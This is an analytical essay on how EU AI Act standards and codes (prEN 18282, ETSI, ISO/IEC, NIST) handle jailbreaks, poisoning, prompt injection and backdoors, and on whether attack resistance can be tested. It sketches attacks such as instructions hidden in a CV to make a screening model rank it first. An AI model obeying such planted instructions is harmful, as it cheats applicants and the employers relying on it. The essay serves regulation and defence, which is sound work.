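Commitment 5, on safety mitigations, covers resistance to jailbreaks. Under Measure 5.1, signatories must take into account how they release the model and implement appropriate safeguards, which must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". The measure's examples include cleaning training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training a model to refuse certain requests, and giving access to vetted users first. All of these have close equivalents in the catalogue.

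Commitment 6, on security mitigations, concerns risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". Measure 6.1 requires a provider to define a security goal that specifies "the threat actors that their security mitigations are intended to protect against", including outsiders and insiders. Measure 6.2 requires safeguards that meet this goal. These measures address people who copy the model's weights or break into the provider's servers, whereas a jailbreaker usually sends messages through the normal interface.

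A model is exempt from Commitment 6, which covers security, if it is less capable than some model that anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. Commitment 5, which covers jailbreaks, has no such exemption. If the Code had put jailbreaks under security, providers of weaker models with systemic risk could have argued that they had no commitment to resist jailbreaks.

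Measure 5.1 settles more of the questions in the table than the catalogue does. It makes the signatory responsible, applies for the model's whole life, and requires the provider to report to the AI Office on its safeguards. But it sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently robust". What counts as sufficient depends on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and providers set their own criteria for that, which the AI Office can question. Two companies could therefore sign the same commitment and test their models against attackers of very different skill.

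### Presumption of conformity

A company that follows a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal gains a presumption of conformity. The Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to show that the company does not comply. If an authority doubts the recruitment company's defences against poisoning, for example, the company can show that it followed the relevant clauses of the standard, and the authority then needs evidence that the system falls short. Without a cited standard, the company would have to persuade the authority that its own methods satisfy Article 15(5).

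The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. If a standard covers poisoning but not prompt injection, the company still has to show in some other way that its handling of prompt injection complies. The Commission's request therefore requires each standard to list the relevant legal requirements that it leaves out or covers only partly. Following every clause also doesn't guarantee that a system is secure. An attack could still succeed, and the company might still have complied, because the Act requires systems to be resilient to attacks, not immune to them.

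Under the 2026 regulation, codes such as the Code of Practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve codes through a formal implementing act, partly because their effect was too limited to need one. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate as an agreed way to present their case, but this doesn't oblige the AI Office to prove that they don't comply. A provider that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard has to show that it complies by other adequate means.

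Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk system is also treated as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital elements. This may save companies duplicate work, but it applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers Article 15's requirements. A declaration about passwords and software updates, for example, would provide little evidence of protection against poisoned training data. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the first standard for that law appeared on 18 November.

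### Missed deadlines and the dates now in force

The standards for high-risk systems are late. European Parliament Research reports that the Commission first requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. After CEN and CENELEC missed it, the Commission renewed the request on 23 June 2025 with a new deadline of 31 August, which they also missed. The renewed request expires on 28 February 2027.

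The EU then postponed the duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation cites the delayed standards as one reason.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office starts to enforce the duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 applies as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment |
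| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law |

Some systems will have longer to comply. If the recruitment company first sells its software in November 2027, the high-risk duties will not apply until the company significantly changes the design, and it can keep selling the same version to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption creates a security problem, because attacks on an unchanged design keep improving.

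EN 18286, the only finished standard, covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that a Commission decision made it applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation five days later. The standard sets requirements for how an organisation defines, runs and maintains its quality management system, which should help a company assign responsibility and keep records. It changes rather little for attacks, although CEN and CENELEC write in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything". How well a system must resist poisoning is a matter for the cybersecurity standard, which was still in development in October.

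The Commission has not yet asked anyone to write standards for general-purpose models. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reported that the Commission was delaying the standards to test the Code of Practice first. The delay was still in place on 21 October 2026, when European Parliament Research updated its briefing. The Commission points providers to the Code instead.

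The EU gave providers of high-risk systems more time because their standards were missing, but it began enforcement against providers of general-purpose models on schedule, even though they have no harmonised standards either. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The difference in treatment is defensible because providers of general-purpose models at least have a detailed code to follow, although a company that chooses not to sign the Code has less guidance.

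### Whether to write standards early

The main argument for early standards is legal certainty. A provider that could lose 3 per cent of its turnover would want to know in advance what "sufficiently robust" means, as would smaller companies that build on its model and can't afford a legal team to argue over the phrase. A common standard would also make it harder for a provider to choose an easy test and call the result adequate.

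The first citation of a high-risk standard came almost three years and five months after the first request. If the Commission requested standards for general-purpose models in January 2027 and the work went at the same pace, the first would be cited around June 2030. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes Commission proposals from October to speed up European standardisation and give smaller companies more of a say. These may shorten the process, but they are still only proposals, and the subject is harder to standardise than most.

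The argument for waiting is that the methods are changing too quickly. Suppose a standard written in early 2025 had required separate classifiers for a model's inputs and outputs, then the best published design. Within a year, Anthropic's researchers had replaced that design because attackers could exploit the separation. Providers who followed the standard would have kept the weaker design, and the presumption of conformity would have protected them. A limit on the percentage of poisoned data would have become outdated just as quickly, after the study by Souly and colleagues.

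This is a strong argument against requiring particular defences, but a weaker one against standards in general. A standard could require a provider to test its safeguards with skilled attackers, report how long they took and what access they had, repeat the tests after major changes, and fix the problems found. These requirements would still have applied after the classifier design changed. Article 55 already calls for "standardised protocols and tools" in evaluation, which somebody has to write. The risk is that companies produce excellent records of weak defences, so the test reports would need enough detail for outsiders to judge the results.

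The Commission should probably request standards on testing and reporting now, because they take a long time to develop, and leave the choice of defences to a code or technical annex that experts can revise every year. The Code's measures could serve as a first draft, much as the catalogue was meant to.

The people who write the standards will be making decisions with legal force. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how standards bodies develop these texts (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Some material on attacks should stay private because a published test set helps attackers prepare, but that doesn't justify hiding who proposed a threshold or why the committee thought 90 planted examples out of 100 was enough.

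## What the draft standards require against each attack

The draft standard that supports Article 15(5) of the AI Act is prEN 18282, on the cybersecurity of AI systems. CEN-CENELEC submitted it on 7 May 2026 for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies collect comments and vote on the text. In Germany, the draft was open for comment until 15 July. Its catalogue record lists it at the enquiry stage and gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date.

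The enquiry may be the only vote on prEN 18282. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary shortcut for AI standards. After a positive enquiry, the standards bodies can skip the usual formal vote, publish the standard, and deal with the comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a fault that a reviewer pointed out in June could still be in the first edition. The planned date is less than six months after the German deadline, which leaves little time for a longer process.

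The draft's introduction, scope, contents list and many of its definitions are free to read. The requirements are in the full text, which costs at least €149.80 from the German standards body. The free pages therefore show which subjects the draft covers, but not how demanding it is.

### Five problems and five kinds of measure

Article 15(5) names five problems: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks or model evasion, confidentiality attacks, and model flaws. It also names five types of measure, which prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these problems. The draft's clause on measures has a part for each problem, with a separate heading for each type of measure. The 25 headings and their text take up about eleven pages.

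Confidentiality attacks extract information that should stay private, such as training data, a model's parameters or the hidden instructions a developer gives it. A model flaw is a weakness in a model's design, configuration or implementation, and it exists whether or not anyone attacks. The grid therefore mixes four kinds of attack with one kind of vulnerability. Elsewhere, the draft has one clause on identifying vulnerabilities and another on identifying threats, and each has a heading for links to the other. A provider could then record jailbreak attempts and weak refusals as two linked entries, without deciding which is the real risk source.

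The free pages define only two of the five kinds of measure. Detection identifies an attack or an attempted attack, and can take place during training, deployment or operation. A control limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack over time, so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk. ISO and NIST use "control" for almost any safeguard, so a company with a long list of controls under one of their standards may have few in the draft's sense.

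All five would apply if someone poisoned the recruitment software company's fine-tuning data to favour applicants who use a certain phrase. Prevention would keep the planted examples out of the training data. Detection might be an alert that applicants who use the phrase are rising in the rankings. The company could respond by restoring the previous model, and resolve the problem by deleting the planted examples and retraining. A control, such as requiring a person to read each application before rejecting it, would limit the damage in the meantime. If the software ranked 2,000 applications a week and nobody noticed the problem for ten weeks, the company would also have to check 20,000 old rankings, because retraining would not correct them.

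The draft covers only security problems specific to AI. Other standards cover ordinary precautions, such as patching servers. They also cover the rest of risk management, although the draft's methods are supposed to feed into it.

### The catalogue's measures in the grid

A company could sort the measures in the catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues into the draft's grid, although the catalogue is laid out differently. The table shows one way to do this for data poisoning and evasion. A dash means that no measure listed for the attack clearly fits.

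| Kind of measure | Data poisoning | Evasion | General measures that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Data cleaning | Adversarial training; robustness certificates (experimental) | Red teaming before release |
| Detect | Data cleaning, when a filter flags planted examples | – | Monitoring; filters on inputs |
| Respond | Poisoning diagnosis | – | Reporting the vulnerability to the model's provider |
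| Resolve | Cleaning the data again and retraining | Adversarial training on the new attack | – |
| Control | – | – | Least privilege |

Four of the ten cells for specific attacks are empty, and three of those four are for evasion. All four concern an attack that is under way or has succeeded, while most of the catalogue's specific measures improve the model before anyone uses it. A committee that copied only the specific measures would have plenty of text on preventing attacks but almost none on responding when prevention fails.

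Some of the measures in the filled cells are also weak. Diagnosis can't help against a dormant backdoor, for example, and retraining removes poison only if the second round of cleaning finds what the first one missed.

A company can often fill the empty cells with measures outside the model. For example, without making its classifier more robust, an identity-checking service could respond to a suspicious face by asking the person to join a video call with staff, and control the damage by delaying large payments from new accounts.

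### One clause for generative models

CEN-CENELEC wrote prEN 18282 for high-risk AI systems. Under its first principle, the draft can also apply to other systems, so the furniture shop could use it voluntarily for the refund chatbot. A high-risk system may contain a general-purpose model, as the recruitment software does. But the draft supports only Article 15(5), not the separate duties of companies that develop the most capable models.

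A single clause, 10.6, covers threats to generative models in at most two pages, without headings for the five kinds of measure. The contents list therefore doesn't show whether a provider has to detect, respond to and control prompt injection as it would poisoning.

Other parts of the draft may cover some of these attacks, since it defines both kinds of prompt injection and counts tampering with retrieved data as poisoning. Its roughly alphabetical list of definitions has no entry for jailbreaking where one would be expected, but it defines model flaws to include those that arise from "insufficient constraints on model behaviour", which is a fairly good description of a model vulnerable to jailbreaks.

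A job applicant might hide an instruction in a CV that tells the model to rank the CV first. This is indirect prompt injection, so clause 10.6 presumably applies. It also fits the draft's definition of model evasion, because the attacker alters the system's correct behaviour on a particular input. On that reading, the company needs all five kinds of measure. Assuming that both clauses apply is safer. The final standard should make this clear, because a company that could choose might well prefer the shorter clause.

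The draft's third principle, that security techniques are not equally mature for every kind of AI system, probably matters most for language models. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use an alternative if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. Some exception of this kind is necessary, because no one can certify a language model against every possible rewording of a request, and strictly requiring it would amount to a ban. The exception may also let a provider adopt a better defence before the committee revises the standard.

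However, a provider could use the exception widely. A company that builds on someone else's model can truthfully write that it can't clean the original training data, inspect the parameters or retrain from scratch. The company writes this justification itself, and a regulator may read it only after something has gone wrong. CEN-CENELEC could reduce the problem by requiring evidence that the alternative achieves the same goal as the measure it replaces.

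### Three related documents

Three other documents cover much of the same material. ETSI, a European standards body, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), or ISO/IEC 27090. In the United States, NIST (2026) is developing "control overlays", which select security controls from its general catalogue and adapt them to AI.

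| Document | Status | Scope | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | Draft, submitted for enquiry in May 2026 | High-risk AI systems; can apply to others | None yet; presumption of conformity if cited |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published December 2025 | AI models and systems, including generative AI, except research systems that nobody will deploy | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published 14 October 2026 | All organisations that develop or use AI | Voluntary guidance |
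| NIST control overlays | Discussion draft for predictive AI, January 2026 | Predictive AI, generative AI, agents and AI developers | Voluntary |

National standards bodies in Europe had until 30 September 2026 to adopt ETSI's standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own, but this duty does not extend to companies that use AI. Estonia's catalogue lists no directive or regulation for the standard, so following it does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A customer could still make the standard binding by writing it into a contract.

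### What ETSI demands

ETSI's standard has 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, a distinction that is important for poisoning.

Developers "shall document" the sources of any public training data, how they collected it and its role in the model. ETSI requires this because people usually discover poisoned data after training, if they discover it at all. With a good record, a developer can check whether a page reported as poisoned was in its training data. But ETSI only recommends ("should") recording the details needed for this check, including each page's address and the date of collection. A developer could argue that it complied by recording that it had collected text from the public web in 2025, which would be useless for finding 250 poisoned documents.

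Another provision requires organisations to "apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs" when they design a model, and again when they revise the model in response to user feedback. The provision doesn't specify how much poisoned data the checks must catch. Developers who give outsiders access to a model through a programming interface must also limit attacks through that interface. ETSI's example is a cap on the rate of requests, which can stop someone from rapidly poisoning a model. ETSI recommends checking logs for signs of poisoning but doesn't require it.

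For adversarial inputs, ETSI requires that systems be "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks". It is more sensible to read this as requiring developers to design for attacks and reduce their effects than to take it literally. A literal reading would rule out nearly every language model, and ETSI acknowledges in another provision that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite all safeguards. The requirement includes no way to measure whether a system withstands attacks, but a separate ETSI specification gives guidance on assessing whether a system conforms.

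The introduction to ETSI's standard mentions indirect prompt injection as a special risk of AI, but none of the provisions names it. The most useful provision against it limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs to function, and calls for a risk assessment of those permissions. An assistant that only summarises email would therefore break the rule if it also had permission to send messages. This makes least privilege a requirement, although compliance with the standard is voluntary.

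The standard also helps to fill the empty cells in the grid. Developers and the businesses that run AI systems must create, test and maintain plans for managing incidents and recovering from them. The businesses that run the systems must also adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI. But the standard only recommends being able to restore a "known good state", such as a model from before the poisoning. It is hard to see how a recovery plan for a poisoned model would work without that ability.

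### Guidance from ISO/IEC and NIST

ISO/IEC 27090 gives companies advice but sets no requirements. According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a summary on a website about security standards, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection. Each gets about a page on what it is, what damage it could do, and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex maps attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets they affect. The standard is therefore useful as a checklist for finding risk sources, much like the catalogue.

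The ISO/IEC 27090 draft is written from the viewpoint of the system's owner and largely leaves out people who misuse an AI system to harm others. It therefore fits someone who attacks a system to steal refunds better than someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get help with a weapon. The European draft's definitions of data poisoning and model theft are based on an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 27090, which should make the two documents easier to use together.

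To build its overlays, NIST first maps the attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues to controls in its general catalogue. It then identifies the controls that an organisation with a moderate level of security should already have, and finally adapts the selected controls to particular uses. One of the two uses in the January outline is recruitment software that reads CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed and does the first screening.

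The outline covers 11 sample controls, five of which belong to the moderate baseline that NIST assumes is already in place. NIST kept the requirement in each control unchanged but added explanations. For vulnerability scanning, it also suggested when to scan, including after significant changes to a model. For least privilege, the explanation recommends separate identities for the software that trains a model, the software that runs it and the software that monitors it, each with access only to the data it needs. This would make it harder for an attacker who took over the monitoring software to poison the training data.

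Familiar controls suit an organisation that already has a security team, but some work poorly for language models. One sample control recommends checking incoming data for system commands, as software does for SQL injection. This may work for a predictive model that reads machine measurements, but a language model can also follow instructions in ordinary sentences, which, as David C warned, attackers can reword endlessly. NIST plans a separate volume for generative AI, which could address this difference.

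The overlays are behind schedule. NIST planned to publish the first drafts for public comment by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only the January outline after its update on 20 October. The page's new title follows a September executive order that told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Organisations are free to adopt whichever of NIST's suggestions apply to them.

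NIST is also preparing a broader Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, summarises a January 2026 discussion of the preliminary draft. That discussion will inform the next version. Neither project yet gives a recruitment company finished requirements for a language model.

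### Building on someone else's model

The recruitment company must secure its high-risk system, but it controls only some of the things that security depends on. It can clean the data it adds through fine-tuning, test the combined dataset, and keep records of its suppliers, but it has no such influence over the original training data.

ETSI's standard requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for model components they make available to others, so the company can check the model's integrity if it downloads it. The standard also requires anyone who intends to use a released model to re-evaluate it. Neither check is likely to reveal a backdoor planted before release. If the company later learns of one, it may have to wait for a new version or switch to another model.

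It can do more about evasion and prompt injection, because these attacks pass through its own product. It could extract only the visible text from CVs, which would remove instructions written in white on a white background. It could also test whether adding an irrelevant sentence changes an applicant's rank. Against confidentiality attacks, it can limit the number of requests and keep one employer's applicants out of data that another employer's system can read. It can report flaws in the model and restrict the affected feature until the developer fixes them.

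The company is therefore strongest on control and weakest on resolving problems in the original model. For example, it can require human review of rejected applicants, but it may not be able to remove a backdoor from the model.

ETSI requires a company that uses an external component to assess the component's AI security risks and investigate it before use. If the model is poorly documented or secured, the company must be able to justify its choice in writing, for example on the grounds that no other supplier exists. It must also add safeguards and share the documentation with users. Under the third principle of prEN 18282, the provider justifies an alternative in its technical documentation, but the principle does not mention telling users. ETSI's approach is better here because employers that use the software can decide whether the explanation is good enough.

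NIST's outline assumes that threat modelling is consistent whether an organisation develops a system itself or buys it. A small company usually can't verify that. The written agreement required by the amended AI Act gives it a chance to ask for things such as test results, information about data sources, and notice before the model changes. ETSI also requires developers to tell the businesses that run their models about threats the developers can't resolve. If the developer refuses to share this information, the recruitment company may need to choose another model or give the software a smaller role, such as summarising applications for a person to rank.

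## Whether resistance to attack can be tested against a fixed requirement

For many products, a standard can specify a test and a pass mark. A laboratory can test whether a fire door resists fire for 30 minutes, for example. It is doubtful whether a similar test could work for AI, because attackers, unlike fires, adapt their methods to the defences they face.

### The sceptical argument

The argument against a fixed test has three premises and a conclusion:

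1. A standard that requires resistance to attack needs a test with a pass mark.
2. A test shows only what the attacks tried in it could do.
3. Real attackers adapt, so they will use attacks that the testers did not try.
4. Therefore, passing the test does not show that a system resists real attackers.

The claim about pass marks is true only of standards that require a particular result, and the Commission's request also allows standards that specify a process. Gipiškis and colleagues don't expect ready-made thresholds for general-purpose AI, but they think legislators and standards writers can define tools and processes that make the judgement easier. Specifying a process doesn't fully answer the sceptic, because the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient, and a company can follow a good process and still produce a system that isn't resilient.

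### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose testers try 300 times to make the furniture shop's chatbot redirect a refund. They pick each message at random from a large collection of attacks, and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. (A quick way to get this limit is to divide three by the number of clean trials.)

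The limit applies only to attacks like those in the collection. If the collection contains only typed messages in English, the result does not measure resistance to messages in Welsh or to instructions hidden in a photograph, and adding more English messages would not change that.

A rate below 1 per cent can also be too high. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chatbot will pass the 300-trial test 97 per cent of the time. But over 50,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

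1 − 0.9999⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 per cent

and attackers will succeed five times on average. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 clean trials. Software can run that many, but human experts can't.

The same pass mark can be strict for one product and far too lenient for another, because successful attacks differ in how much harm they cause. A large retailer might tolerate five stolen refunds of €400, which would cost it €2,000, but five sets of usable instructions for a nerve agent would be a disaster.

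### Attackers who know the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to re-test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

This is strong evidence against a pass mark based on a fixed collection of old attacks, but much weaker evidence against testing in general, because better tests exposed the weak defences. A standard could require testers to know how a defence works and adapt their attacks to it. A pass would then mean that skilled people who knew the defence had failed to beat it with the time and equipment they had. Later attackers might still do better, but the test would be closer to a real attack.

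Many real attackers also don't adapt much. Vassilev and colleagues argue that testing before release can block many kinds of attack, so that succeeding takes more effort or skill than would-be attackers can muster. Someone trying to get a free product may give up after an evening, though a government agency probably won't. A test can therefore show resistance to some real attackers, provided the testers specify which ones.

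### Theoretical limits

According to Vassilev and colleagues, many machine learning tasks have no algorithm with proven security, so designing defences is an improvised and fallible process. They cite a proof that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. They also cite a result that a model can't be used to detect and block every forbidden output. Detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, so adding a detector doesn't avoid the difficulty.

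The proof about prompts shows that a successful attack exists, but not how long it takes to find. Any combination lock can be opened by trying every combination, but people still use these locks because that takes too long. So the proof counts against promises of complete resistance, but it doesn't rule out a requirement that attacks be hard to find.

The limits of testing may be more severe for backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues describe research on a kind of backdoor that is undetectable in principle. If attackers could plant one in practice, no test of the finished model would reveal it. A standard would then have to control who can alter the model and its training data.

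Tests show only what the attacks tried could do, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined set. This method, called formal verification, is expensive, so companies in other fields mainly use it where regulation requires it. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that applying it to today's large and frequently changing models needed more research. Verifying the ordinary software around a model is much easier. A furniture shop could prove that its payment software never sends a refund above €50 without knowing how the language model works.

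### Weak evaluation

Many published tests are weaker than theory requires them to be. Vassilev and colleagues say that the field lacks reliable benchmarks, so papers rely on different assumptions and their results often can't be compared. They think researchers who propose a defence should also try to break it. This is slow and difficult, and a researcher who does it well may end up with nothing to publish. As a result, new defences often look strong until someone tries an attack that their inventors did not foresee.

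They also recommend measuring robustness together with other properties, such as accuracy. With a pass mark for robustness alone, a chatbot that refused every request would pass, because it would withstand every jailbreak. A standard could prevent this with two pass marks, for example that at most 1 per cent of attacks succeed and that at least 95 per cent of ordinary requests get a proper answer. Two measures make it hard to rank products when one is more robust and the other more accurate, but a standard only has to check that each product meets both pass marks.

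### Red teaming as evidence

Gipiškis and colleagues call red teaming and other evaluations "necessary but not sufficient", since a clean result can be a false negative.

How strongly a clean report suggests that a chatbot is safe depends on how good the testers are at finding weaknesses. Suppose that 50 of 100 chatbots have a serious weakness. A red team that finds such weaknesses 80 per cent of the time will miss ten of the weak chatbots and pass 60 chatbots in total, so one in six of those that pass is weak. A team that finds only 20 per cent of weaknesses will pass 90 chatbots, of which 40 are weak. That is 44 per cent, only slightly lower than the 50 per cent among all 100 chatbots.

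A standard could assess testing teams by giving them systems with known weaknesses and counting how many they find. This would expose a team that was making only a token effort, though it would not measure a team's ability to discover a completely new kind of attack.

Because red teaming is expensive, Gipiškis and colleagues suggest using benchmarks as an early warning. If benchmark scores correlate with red-team results, a developer can run benchmarks often and red-team the model when the scores get worse. Benchmarks can't replace red teaming, partly because public ones have to leave out sensitive questions, such as those about weapons, and because a model may have seen a benchmark's questions during training.

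### Pass marks set by effort

A standard could be based on how long experts need to break a safeguard. Testing only whether they can break it no longer separates good products from bad ones, because the UK AI Security Institute's testers have broken every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A standard could require a model to withstand, for example, 40 hours of work by a team with a stated level of skill.

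Security laboratories already score smartcards, such as bank cards, by effort. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives an attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. More points mean a harder attack, and so a more secure card. Testing a new chip from scratch takes about three person-months. The laboratory scores finding the attack separately from repeating it on another card, then adds the two scores. These are the points for time:

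| Time needed | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| Over a month | 5 | 8 |

On this scale, the improvement from ten minutes to seven hours that Davies reported adds one point for the time needed to find the attack. If other people can copy the jailbreak in minutes, the time needed to repeat it adds none. The other factors could add points, but a defence still scores low if one expert can beat it in a day and others can then repeat the attack immediately.

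The scoring also depends on how long an attack stays useful. ENISA gives the example of a card whose keys the issuer deactivates within days of a reported loss. An attack that takes a week to extract the keys is "not practical", however reliably it works. An AI provider could get the same benefit by fixing jailbreaks faster than attackers find them. Anthropic took about three weeks to fix the jailbreak reported in Fable 5 in June 2026, so providers may still be far from doing this.

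Smartcard laboratories also have a rule for tests that use "open samples", on which testers can bypass some protections and so finish considerably faster. The testers score the attack as they performed it, adding up to nine points for how hard the samples are to obtain, and then estimate the score for an attacker without them. Normally the lower score counts. A standard for AI would need a similar rule, since OpenAI gave the UK's testers prototypes with some safeguards removed.

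The number of hours a team needs to break a system is an imprecise measure of its resistance, especially from a single test. If a team is equally likely to succeed in any given hour, one success after seven hours is compatible with a true average of about 2 to 276 hours (at 95 per cent confidence). If ten teams averaged seven hours, the range would narrow to about 4 to 15 hours. Whether a product met a standard based on one team's time would therefore depend largely on luck.

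A safeguard that meets a fixed requirement in hours will also take less time to break as attackers' tools improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. If attackers' speed doubled at the same rate, a safeguard that took 40 hours to break would take ten after 16 months. Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard, arguing that a defence does not offer the kind of security that cryptography provides if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours.

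### Adapting effort scores to AI

The smartcard rules build on a general method for scoring attack effort, set out in ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (4th edition, 2026). That standard covers every kind of IT product but contains nothing specific to deep learning. A proposed standard, ISO/IEC 25959, would adapt the method to deep learning, starting with image recognition.

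BSI's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* describes a proposal to score each attack by the effort it requires. This is partly meant to save time for laboratories, which have to search published research for attacks that might work on a product. Between 2022 and 2024, about 2,750 papers had "adversarial attacks" in their titles, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. A laboratory could use the scores to rule out attacks that require more effort than the attacker it is testing against could manage. The scores would use measures familiar to AI researchers, such as computing time and the number of queries to the model.

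Eight national standards bodies supported the project, and the editors are now also considering language models and agents. According to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the programme entry for a 1 October conference talk, they were still developing realistic attack scenarios. Testing the scores on a model product may become a separate project. Until someone runs that test, nobody knows whether two laboratories would give the same attack the same score.

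### Process requirements and safety cases

Process requirements specify what a developer must do. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists nine high-priority steps as a minimum for developers of large models. These include setting limits on risk, using red teams, and checking all nine steps before each major decision to proceed. Developers must also track important risks that nobody can yet measure, including some vulnerabilities to poisoning, and a test with a pass mark would leave these risks out.

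With process requirements, an auditor can check whether a company took each step, and the steps remain useful when attacks change. Meeting the requirements is good evidence that a company took care, but only indirect evidence that its model resists attack, because a company could take all nine steps and still release a model that a skilled attacker breaks in ten minutes.

A safety case connects the two. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and rail have long used safety cases. The furniture shop's case might combine three claims: red teaming found few wordings that redirect a refund, customers get an email and a day to object, and payment software caps total refunds to changed accounts at €5,000 a year. Because the cap holds even if every attack succeeds, the shop can show that its losses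 from this attack are bounded without showing that its chatbot resists it.

This is the best reply to the sceptic where a payment limit can contain the harm. No payment limit can contain the harm from dangerous information, so a safety case about weapons has to rely more on the safeguards. Anthropic's tests of its 2026 classifiers would provide some of the evidence. But the findings of one high-risk jailbreak and no universal jailbreak come from the same bounty programme. The same flaw in the programme could affect both, so counting them as independent evidence would overstate the case. Someone also needs to revise the safety case when new evidence appears, such as the UK institute's automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks.

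### Independent testing and retesting

Outside testers have less reason than a provider to want a good result. They can also use the same methods on several companies' models, which makes the results easier to compare. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute evaluated more than 30 models in its first two years. Its testers have broken every system so far, so their failure to break one would be more informative than an untried team's failure.

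But the institute had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, so outsiders could not check most of them. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that private auditors may depend on the developer for work, lack expertise in a particular risk, or have to keep their findings confidential. They suggest giving early access to auditors whom the provider did not choose. This independence would make the reports more honest, but it would not make the testers better at finding attacks.

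Any result also applies only to the version tested. Gipiškis and colleagues recommend giving red teams the final version of a model before release, because late fine-tuning can introduce new vulnerabilities. They also recommend testing again after large increases in a model's size, data or computation. US officials tested Fable 5's new safeguards after the June 2026 change, but Anthropic's figure of more than 99 per cent blocked covers only the technique that prompted the change.

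Retesting can make a weak product look strong if the provider keeps only the best result. Suppose a provider makes 20 versions of a chatbot, each of which yields to 1 per cent of attacks. Each version has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a test that requires it to resist 300 attacks in a row. The chance that at least one passes is about 63 per cent, although all 20 are equally vulnerable. A standard should therefore require providers to report the result of every run and to use fresh attacks each time.

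### Attacker knowledge and acceptance criteria in prEN 18282

Clause 11 of CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard covers testing in at most four pages. Its headings include several of the measures discussed above, such as red-team testing and "life cycle triggers", the events after which a provider has to test again. The clause also has separate headings for poisoning, adversarial attacks and confidentiality.

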